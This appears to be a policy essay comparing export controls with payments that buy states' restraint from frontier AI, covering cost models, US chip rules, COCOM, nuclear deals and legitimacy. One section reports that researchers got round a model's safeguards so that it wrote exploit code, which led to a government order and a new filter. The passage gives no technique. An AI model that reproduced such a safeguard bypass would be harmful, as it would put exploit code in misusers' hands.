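| 2 | 25 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 80 | 70 | 30 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 160 | 150 | 70 |

Without export controls, the governments are overwhelmed in year three. Controls that double the cost postpone this to year four. The controls stay equally strict throughout, but the delay lasts only as long as the cost takes to halve. By Egan's figure, better algorithms halved the necessary computing power about every eight months. At that rate, controls that doubled the price of computing power would add a delay of about eight months, and less once cheaper hardware is counted.

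Better enforcement could add more time than that. If the governments found a way to hold back 200 actors on the same budget, they would cope until year five even without export controls. Sytsma recommends investing in enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. He finds that a regime fails only when three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. Falling costs therefore don't make failure inevitable. He would use the time gained to build defences and to control the other things an attacker needs to turn an AI capability into harm.

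The model covers one fixed capability, but frontier AI keeps changing. Matching the best AI system of 2026 may get cheaper every year, yet a state could still fall further behind the best system available because the cost of training at the frontier is rising. Denial should therefore keep a state from the frontier for longer than it can keep a particular capability from spreading. A treaty that banned all AI systems above a fixed level would have to prevent that spread, which is harder.

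Supply controls on nuclear technology have weakened in a similar way. In *International Security* in 2014, R. Scott Kemp argued that many developing countries could build basic gas centrifuges without foreign help. The designs date from the early Cold War, and ordinary machine tools have improved much since then. Export controls on specialised parts do little to stop a state that can make adequate parts itself, so Kemp wanted governments to focus more on why states want weapons.

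The comparison with AI chips is imperfect because a state that wants frontier AI has to keep up with chips that are getting harder to make. An old centrifuge design can still supply a bomb program, since the amount of enriched uranium a bomb needs doesn't rise each year. Kemp's argument fits a fixed AI capability better, because a developer can eventually reproduce it on older or fewer chips.

### What waiting does to the price

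A government that plans to use denial first and negotiate later has to consider what the other state expects. The state with a 10% chance of success has a price of restraint of 5. Suppose it expects its chance to rise to 20% and its cost to halve to 2.5 by next year, which would raise its price to 17.5. If it values next year's gains at 90% of this year's, waiting is worth 15.75 to it, so it won't sign a permanent agreement today for 5. Controls that the state expects to fade therefore save much less than their present effect suggests.

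The payer could buy restraint one year at a time, but the price would rise each year. More states would also need paying, since the model predicts that more of them will find the capability worth having.

If the state expects controls to tighten, it may instead settle early or rush to build while it can. Whether time favours the United States in a negotiation with China depends on how much computing power each side will have. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, projects the ratio between the computing power installed in the United States and that available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

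| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let China rent through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce controls strictly and withdraw H200 licenses | 12 | 17 | 5 |

In three of the four cases, the American advantage is smaller in 2030 than in 2027. It is larger only in the case that combines strict enforcement with slow Chinese progress. If the ratio is a fair guide to bargaining strength, a president willing to give up controls in return for an agreement would usually do better to make the offer soon. But the ratio leaves out the quality of each side's models, and Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier with far fewer chips.

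Rhodium Group considers an inconsistent mix of the two policies more likely than either one alone. Fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence among White House advisers would keep the United States from committing to one course. Meanwhile, Beijing would continue to pursue self-reliance.

### How long the American rules lasted

Most of the chip controls that ended did so within months. The table counts from the month when BIS introduced each one.

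| Control | Began | Ended or changed | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link-speed test for chips | October 2022 | November 2023, when BIS replaced it with a stricter test | 13 months |
| Refusal by default of H200-class chips for China | October 2022 | January 2026 | 39 months |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcement | 4 months |
| Block on H20 sales to China | April 2025 | July 2025, when officials promised licenses | 3 months |
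| Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | November 2025, when BIS suspended it | 6 weeks |
| Controls on chipmaking tools for China | October 2022 | Still in force in December 2026 | Over 4 years |

The AI Diffusion Rule stayed on the books for another 18 months after BIS gave up enforcing it on 13 May 2025.

Only the link-speed test failed for a technical reason. Nvidia designed chips to pass it, and BIS responded by tightening the rule. Political decisions ended or suspended the other four. Lawfare, a publication on national security law and policy, attributes President Trump's reversal on chip controls partly to months of pressure from Jensen Huang. China's restrictions on rare earths led the US to suspend the Affiliates Rule. The tool controls have lasted much longer, although BIS has revised them several times. They may be easier to defend at home because the chip designers who lobby hardest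 don't make the tools, but Chinese retaliation could still change that.

Lifting an export control may not undo all its effects. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that permission to sell H200 chips eases Chinese AI companies' shortage of computing power in the short term, but doesn't appear to have changed China's push to replace American technology. The United States could therefore lose the benefit of denial without making China as dependent on American technology as it was before.

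Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and wants sustained investment in American innovation alongside narrower controls. That would make the American lead depend less on how long any one rule stays in force.

### What allies added in the Cold War

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) lasted from 1949 to 1994. The United States and its allies used it to restrict sales of military and advanced civilian technology to the Soviet Union, other communist countries in Europe, and China. COCOM had no treaty. Officials met in Paris to agree on lists of controlled goods, and each government enforced them through its own laws. An exception for a sensitive sale generally required every member's agreement, so a buyer turned down in one member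 country couldn't simply go to another.

That arrangement also made the controls harder to abandon. A new American president could change American rules but not those of Britain, France or Japan. The chip controls have some support abroad, since the Netherlands and Japan restrict some chipmaking tools. But no committee votes on exceptions, and the US government reopened sales of the H20 and H200 on its own authority.

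Chatham House warns that when countries act alone, evaders tend to exploit the gaps between their rules. Allies can close some of these gaps by agreeing on common rules, but each ally then has a say in how strict those rules are. During the Korean War, COCOM's members agreed to control trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. Britain abandoned the extra restrictions in 1957 because it wanted the trade, and most other members followed. So COCOM survived for decades partly by accepting weaker controls than the United States wanted.

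CoCom, the Western export-control committee during the Cold War, didn't prevent all forbidden sales. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers, with control systems from Norway's Kongsberg. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* concludes that the committee delayed its adversaries' technological development but didn't prevent them from acquiring technology.

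COCOM's members dissolved it after its target, the Soviet Union, collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, gives no member a veto over another's sales. COCOM's 45 years show how long denial can last when allies agree on the threat, but its members were military allies that traded little with the Soviet Union. China is one of the largest customers for chipmaking tools, so allied governments would have to give up much more business to maintain similar controls for as long.

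### How nuclear deals ended

The Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea, signed in October 1994, lasted about eight years. By 2002 the reactors promised to North Korea were years late, and workers poured the first concrete only that August. In October the United States confronted North Korea over its secret uranium programme, and the consortium supplying fuel oil under the agreement then stopped deliveries. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

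The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran took effect in January 2016 and lasted less than 28 months before the United States withdrew in May 2018, while Iran was still within the main limits. President Trump objected that important restrictions would expire and that the agreement left out Iran's missiles. Iran later broke the limits in turn, and the United Nations restored its sanctions in September 2025.

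Cheating by the recipient and poor delivery by the payer both contributed to the first collapse, and a change of government in the payer country caused the second. Neither agreement collapsed because of technology. Both still lasted fairly long compared with American chip rules. The full bargain with Iran lasted longer than the AI Diffusion Rule, the H20 block and the Affiliates Rule combined.

South Korea's nuclear restraint has lasted about half a century. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and gave up its planned plutonium plant the next year. Its scientists later carried out some small undeclared experiments, but it has never built a bomb. In return, the United States provides continuing military protection, which it could withdraw.

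The United States had to strengthen even this arrangement when South Korea began to doubt its value. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew. That April the United States gave Seoul a larger part in planning for the use of American nuclear weapons, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The South Korean case is more encouraging than the Iranian one, but an alliance with tens of thousands of American troops in the country is much harder to abandon than sanctions relief. It would also be difficult to offer China anything similar.

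### Why instalments help, and when they stop helping

Paying in instalments limits what either side can lose if the other stops cooperating. Under the Agreed Framework, the consortium could cancel the next shipment of oil, and North Korea could restart the frozen plants. Both had a reason to continue as long as each valued the next exchange more than what it could gain by stopping.

The large reactors did not fit this pattern well. North Korea would get little from them until they were finished, so every delay gave it another reason to doubt that it would receive them.

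Instalments also make a deal easier for the payer to leave, because a new government that dislikes its predecessor's bargain can stop paying without having to recover anything. The payer might deposit some benefits in advance with a third party, which would release them as long as the recipient complies. That would protect the recipient against a change of policy for a few years, but the payer would have less control over its money.

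Future payments may also become a weaker incentive for restraint as AI advances. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The states repeatedly choose whether to comply with mutual restraint, race openly, or cheat in secret. In the model, the threat of punishment becomes a weaker deterrent as AGI seems closer, because less time remains to punish a cheat.

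The same problem would affect yearly payments. In the earlier nuclear example, payments of 9 a year were worth 90 because the state expected them to continue indefinitely. If the state expects AGI in three years and thinks nobody will keep paying after that, the remaining payments are worth only about 24, and once a single payment remains, cheating costs the state only 9.

RAND suggests that governments agree in advance on rewards or penalties that would still matter after AGI arrives, and tie them to how each state behaved beforehand. For example, states that kept their promises could be guaranteed a share of the later economic gains. That guarantee would be hard to believe, since the state that built AGI might no longer need anyone's cooperation. In RAND's model, though, a state that fears its own cheating could cause a catastrophe has a reason to comply even without payment. This fear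 does less to stop a state that simply wants to build AGI first.

Domestic oversight also affects how long restraint can hold. A government with no register of its large data centres and no power to audit them can't show that its companies are complying, even if it wants to. RAND recommends that governments treat licensing, audits and registers of computing power as security measures as well as regulation, because a restraint agreement depends on the evidence they supply.

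### The June 2026 order

In June 2026, an order applied export controls to AI already in commercial use, cutting off Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic had released the two, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, and they shared an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

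Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June. An American official confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

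The US government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had to stop any foreign national from using either model without a license, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its other models available.

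Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it says that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including several of its own older models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the order was unnecessary, and most of the public evidence about the bypass comes from the company. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also refuses more harmless requests.

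The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. According to his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, after BIS reviewed the risk of diversion. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day, but some of its foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

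The order lasted 18 days. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models for testing, faster warnings about ways to bypass its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus article, argues that the controls were hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That probably helped end them. But the government obtained a new filter and several commitments before lifting the controls, so the reversal doesn't show that it gained nothing. The controls may have worked better as pressure on an American company than as a way to deny foreigners a capability.

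### What the order means for payment in access

Suppose a state had forgone its own frontier programme in return for access to Fable 5. It would have lost that access on 12 June because of a dispute about an American product's safeguards, even if inspectors had certified that it was keeping its promises. This is a worse risk for the recipient than losing access only for cheating, because the recipient can't avoid it by complying.

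A contract with the company wouldn't have solved the problem, because the government ordered the suspension. Woodward and Rogoyski note that users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. A recipient would need a guarantee from the supplier's government, preferably one with compensation it could collect if access ended.

Users lost about 5% of a year's access to Fable 5, which a state might tolerate. But on the first evening of the interruption, nobody knew whether it would last days or years. A state that had closed its own programme couldn't restart it quickly enough to help in a crisis. It could keep an older model with downloadable weights in reserve, which would protect its basic services but not give it frontier AI.

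The next suspension could last longer. This one also cut off American customers, which presumably added to the pressure to end it after 18 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to assess whether they need ways to determine users' nationality. If AI companies install such checks, a future government could cut off only foreigners and would face less pressure to restore access.

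A supplier that pays in AI access could also reduce the quality of that access without cutting it off. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as a step towards giving countries different versions of the same AI system. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A recipient that was promised "access to American AI" might end up with a weaker version than the one sold in the United States. An agreement could guard against this by specifying the quality of the service, for example by letting the recipient test its version against the domestic one.

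Users who distrust the supplier may turn to alternatives that nobody can withdraw. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how people choose between governed and ungoverned ways of getting AI when policy changes their relative costs, and finds that such policies can backfire by speeding up uncontrolled spread. Interruptions like the one in June make a hosted American model less attractive than a downloadable one. If enough users move, the supplier can no longer monitor how they use AI and has less access to offer in exchange for restraint.

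## Whether other states accept denial or payment as legitimate

Legitimacy here means that states accept a rule as rightful. A government can follow a rule it doesn't accept, but one that complies just to keep buying chips will presumably stop once it finds another seller.

Legitimacy may also affect the price of restraint. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. In experiments, people often refuse small shares. Governments may be more calculating, but a government that would refuse an offer of 5 as insulting has a price above 5, even if accepting would leave it materially better off.

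### Compensated compared with what?

In the earlier example, a state wanted 15 to forgo frontier AI while it could buy chips freely, but only 5 once controls had halved its odds. If the country that imposed the controls now pays it 5, the state is as well off as it would be running its weakened programme, so the payment fully compensates it for its promise. But the state is still 10 worse off than before the controls, which is exactly the amount the payer saved. The payer could make up this loss by paying 15, but the controls would then have saved it nothing.

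The philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" distinguishes threats from offers by whether they would leave someone worse or better off than in the normal or expected course of events. In one example, a drug dealer tells a regular customer that he will supply him today only if the customer beats somebody up. This is a threat, because the customer expected to buy as usual. If the police have arrested the dealer and a stranger who had nothing to do with the arrest proposes the same exchange, it is an offer.

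American companies were China's usual suppliers of advanced AI chips until October 2022. If Washington proposed to reopen sales in return for restraint, it would resemble the dealer if the baseline is 2021, but look more like the stranger if the baseline is 2026, after four years of controls. Unlike the stranger, however, Washington caused the shortage.

"Expected" can also refer to what someone ought to do. Nozick imagines an owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a favour. This is an offer compared with the usual beatings, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. When the two baselines differ, Nozick suggests using the one the recipient prefers. On that view, controls don't become a fair baseline just by lasting. But if they become normal, China can call the proposal a threat only by showing that it was entitled to the chips.

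| Baseline | Value of the programme to the state | Result of accepting 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The state can buy chips freely | 15 | It loses 10 |
| The controls are in force | 5 | It breaks even |
| No state may build frontier AI | 0 | It gains 5 |

People who think frontier AI endangers everyone might choose the last baseline, under which no state has a right to build it and so none is owed compensation for giving it up. But that baseline would also apply to the payer, and a government that is still building frontier AI can't easily tell others that they have no right to build it.

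A proposal can be a threat and still be legitimate, as when governments threaten people with prison. But whoever makes the threat needs a justification beyond the other side's agreement.

### What treaty and trade law allow

Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter. At the conference that drafted the convention, 19 states proposed extending this rule to economic and political pressure. Western governments objected, and in 1969 the conference condemned such pressure in a separate declaration instead. An agreement to forgo frontier AI would therefore probably be valid even if a state signed it only because of chip controls.

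The International Court of Justice similarly found in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, that a state may stop trading with another unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it to continue. But the court held that the American embargo broke a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries.

The United States and China have treaty obligations to each other as members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). China began a WTO dispute over the chip controls in December 2022 by requesting consultations. Its complaint relies mainly on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which generally forbids members to discriminate between other members or to restrict exports through bans and quotas. The United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security, according to *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* (Inquirer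 Business). *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) reports that China has revised its complaint three times but that no panel has heard it.

GATT's Article XXI lets a member take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. The United States has long maintained that WTO panels can't review a government's use of this exception. Panels have rejected that view since 2019, when one ruled on Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine. That panel accepted Russia's defence, but only after checking that an emergency existed. In December 2022, panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs and its rule on labelling goods from Hong Kong, because they found no sufficiently grave emergency.

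Jaffe expects the United States to show fairly easily that it has a security interest in restricting chips and that the controls plausibly serve it. A panel might still find no emergency. The United States would have a better chance under another part of the exception, which covers goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. Press reports that the Chinese military has obtained Nvidia chips would help its case. Jaffe calls the outcome a close call because no panel has yet applied that part to export controls. Kim (2025), writing mainly about American chip subsidies, argues more strictly that panels limit the exception to war or a complete break in relations.

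The defence based on military supply fits a control meant to keep chips from China's army better than one meant to make a later agreement cheaper. Even if the United States lost, the ruling might change little, because Washington has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, and a losing government can still appeal to that body even though it is unable to hear the case.

### Votes on a right to technology

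China also took the argument to the UN General Assembly, where it proposed a resolution in 2021 on the peaceful use of technology. The United Nations reports that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 75 votes to 55, with 43 abstentions. The full Assembly then passed *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) by 78 to 53, with 32 abstentions, which means only about 40% of the UN's 193 members voted for it.

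The UN General Assembly passed further resolutions titled *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* in 2022 and 2024. In the 2024 resolution, members expressed concern about "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports of peaceful technology, especially to developing countries. They also agreed that no state should abuse the right to peaceful technology to spread weapons.

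These resolutions aren't binding. The 2024 text concerns nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and doesn't mention AI chips, so voting for it doesn't imply opposition to chip controls. The votes still suggest that many governments think access to peaceful technology shouldn't depend only on the seller's discretion.

### Objecting to a place in the middle tier

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the middle tier, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). Fourteen of the 17 belong to NATO.

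The European Commission objected the same day. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk", and so should be able to buy American chips without limits. China Daily (2026) reports that Virkkunen used nearly the same words in June 2026, after Washington cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

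The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* (Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs) complained about the three countries' exclusion from the top tier and warned of artificial divisions in the EU's single market and damage to their national AI industries. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, objected to unequal treatment of EU members and NATO allies.

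The Europeans objected to being controlled themselves. They didn't dispute the United States' right to sort countries into tiers or ask it to lift the limits on India or China. Washington could have answered most of their complaint by moving all 17 countries to the top tier, without making the rule any fairer to the rest of the world.

### Singapore and Malaysia comply

Singapore distinguishes rules it helped make or is bound by from those another country imposes alone. In February 2025 a minister, Tan See Leng, told parliament that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*. Singapore's export law follows multilateral regimes, including the UN Security Council's.

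The government kept to this position after the November 2026 rule required licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore was "not here to implement or enforce" foreign controls, but expected companies to comply and could help American officials carry out checks. CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* reports that at the same briefing he welcomed a Chinese proposal for a year of AI cooperation with Southeast Asia.

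A week later Wong said the two governments were working out a way for America to "do its own enforcement". The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* reports that Singapore had asked Washington for information to help its investigation of Megaspeed but had received only some of it. Singapore's ministries also wanted to arrange "trusted access" for local companies, AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports. American companies operating in Singapore already had an exemption.

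Malaysia went further towards enforcing the rule. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that anyone who wants American chips has to follow American rules (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*). On 1 December he asked Washington for a list of buyers because Malaysia didn't know who was importing the chips it was supposed to track (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*).

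Malaysia's second finance minister also promised to comply, and played down the likely cost. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that, in the worst case estimated by the bank CIMB, the rule could cut Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. Data centres and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026. With that much investment dependent on American chips, the government has good reason to cooperate whether or not it thinks the rule is fair.

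Neither government argued that Chinese companies should have the chips. That could mean they accept controls on China, or that they saw nothing to gain by defending someone else's access. So although their cooperation is good evidence that Washington can get compliance, it only weakly suggests that they see the controls as legitimate.

### China objects for others as well

China objects both to export controls on itself and to American control over other countries' trade. Its foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it interfered in China's normal trade with others, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and also asked for talks (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*).

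In May 2025, after BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere might violate American rules, China said the guidance deprived other countries of their right to develop AI. SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'* reports that China also said anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. A company in a third country could therefore face penalties from China for obeying the United States.

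China has itself banned mineral exports, so it is hard to read these statements as opposition to export controls in general. Its complaint about third countries also serves its commercial interests, since Huawei wants to sell chips to them, but the complaint may still be right.

### A supplier's right to refuse

Advocates of denial can reply that nobody has a duty to sell dangerous technology. A chemical company may refuse to supply someone it suspects of making explosives, and the customer can't demand compensation for the bomb he would have built. On this view, the state in the example was never entitled to foreign chips, so the fair baseline is what it could do without them, and the fair price of its restraint is 5.

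Security can also justify treating states unequally if they pose different risks. The November rule meets that condition better than the AI Diffusion Rule did. BIS chose the five countries for their risk of diversion. The AI Diffusion Rule put Spain in the top tier but not Portugal, and it is harder to see why chips in Portugal would have been so much riskier.

The dispute over China is partly about whether the companies building its most advanced models are tied to its military. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* maintains that these companies are civilian and have little or no connection to the military. If so, controls justified on military grounds restrict far more companies than they should. But the same chips can serve civilian or military purposes, and reported military purchases of Nvidia chips suggest that a seller can't rely on a buyer being civilian.

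The right to refuse is also narrower than the controls. It clearly covers an American company's own chips, but American rules also restrict Taiwanese chips and Dutch tools that depend on American technology. Washington can say that it shared this technology on conditions, but it is still telling others what they may sell. The Cairo Review says the 2022 rules dragged Japan and the Netherlands "unwillingly" into the dispute. Taiwan, whose companies make most of the restricted chips, asked to join the WTO consultations, citing its industry's 26% share of global chip revenue, according to a letter from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR).

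The article's larger objection is that no set of safety rules can be accepted worldwide without China, and that the controls keep China from taking part. Other disputes between the United States and China could also have prevented cooperation. But an agreement on restraint needs China's consent, so if the controls make its government less willing to sign anything, they defeat the purpose of lowering the price of an agreement.

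### Payment can be unfair too

Paying each state its price rewards the states most able to build frontier AI. In the earlier example, a state with odds of 60% gets 55, one with odds of 20% gets 15, and one with odds of 5% gets nothing. All three face the same dangers from AI, and the last is probably the poorest. The payer could give all three 55, but that would raise the total from 70 to 165.

A state may also accept a payment only because it has nothing better. This is most troubling when the payer removed the alternatives, as in the deal for 5, but a country can also be in a weak position that nobody caused. In *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Ahmed and Chorev (2026) expect that the gap between middle powers and the leading ones may grow. If it does, a payment that seemed reasonable at signing could look worse every year as the recipient falls further behind.

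Payment can also make a hierarchy permanent, because the payer keeps building what it pays others to forgo. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has drawn this complaint for decades. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons in return for a promise, with no deadline, to pursue disarmament. India never joined, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Most of them had kept the older treaty's terms for decades without being persuaded that those terms were fair.

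A government may also accept payment to forgo frontier AI without its citizens' consent and spend the money on itself, while they bear the loss of independence or growth. Denial is worse in this respect, because the states imposing it ask neither the citizens nor their government.

### What might make either more acceptable

Published criteria would let a state see why it has its status and argue that the seller has made a mistake. Belfield's proposal to sell advanced chips only to states with certified AI regulation comes close to this. The international certifying agency would also have a duty to promote research and share benefits. States might trust the agency's decisions more than those of a government whose companies compete with theirs.

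Criteria are more useful if a state can improve its status by meeting them. India's history with export controls is encouraging. It had long criticised the supplier groups that control sensitive technology as discriminatory, and the United States imposed sanctions on it after its 1998 nuclear tests. India passed a stronger export-control law in 2005, and in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to let its members sell India civilian nuclear technology. By early 2018 India had joined three other supplier groups and was helping to run controls like those it had criticised.

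But India got this treatment partly because Washington wanted a partner against China. India also kept its nuclear weapons, and Pakistan asked for a similar exception and didn't get one. Making an exception for one favoured country may win its support but convince others that the rules are arbitrary.

Giving buyer states a say in export controls would address Singapore's distinction between multilateral and unilateral controls, but those states would probably use it to weaken the controls, as Britain and other COCOM members did in 1957. Buyers would presumably push harder for looser controls than those allies did. A state that pays others to forgo frontier AI can more easily share decisions about the benefits with them, as O'Keefe proposes. It could also accept limits on its own AI, which would answer the complaint about hierarchy better than a larger payment would.

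Publishing the criteria would be awkward for a government that uses denial mainly to pay less for restraint. It could openly promise a state chips once that state stops smuggling or regulates its AI companies, but it would have more trouble announcing that it is withholding chips so that the state will later accept a payment of 5 instead of 15.
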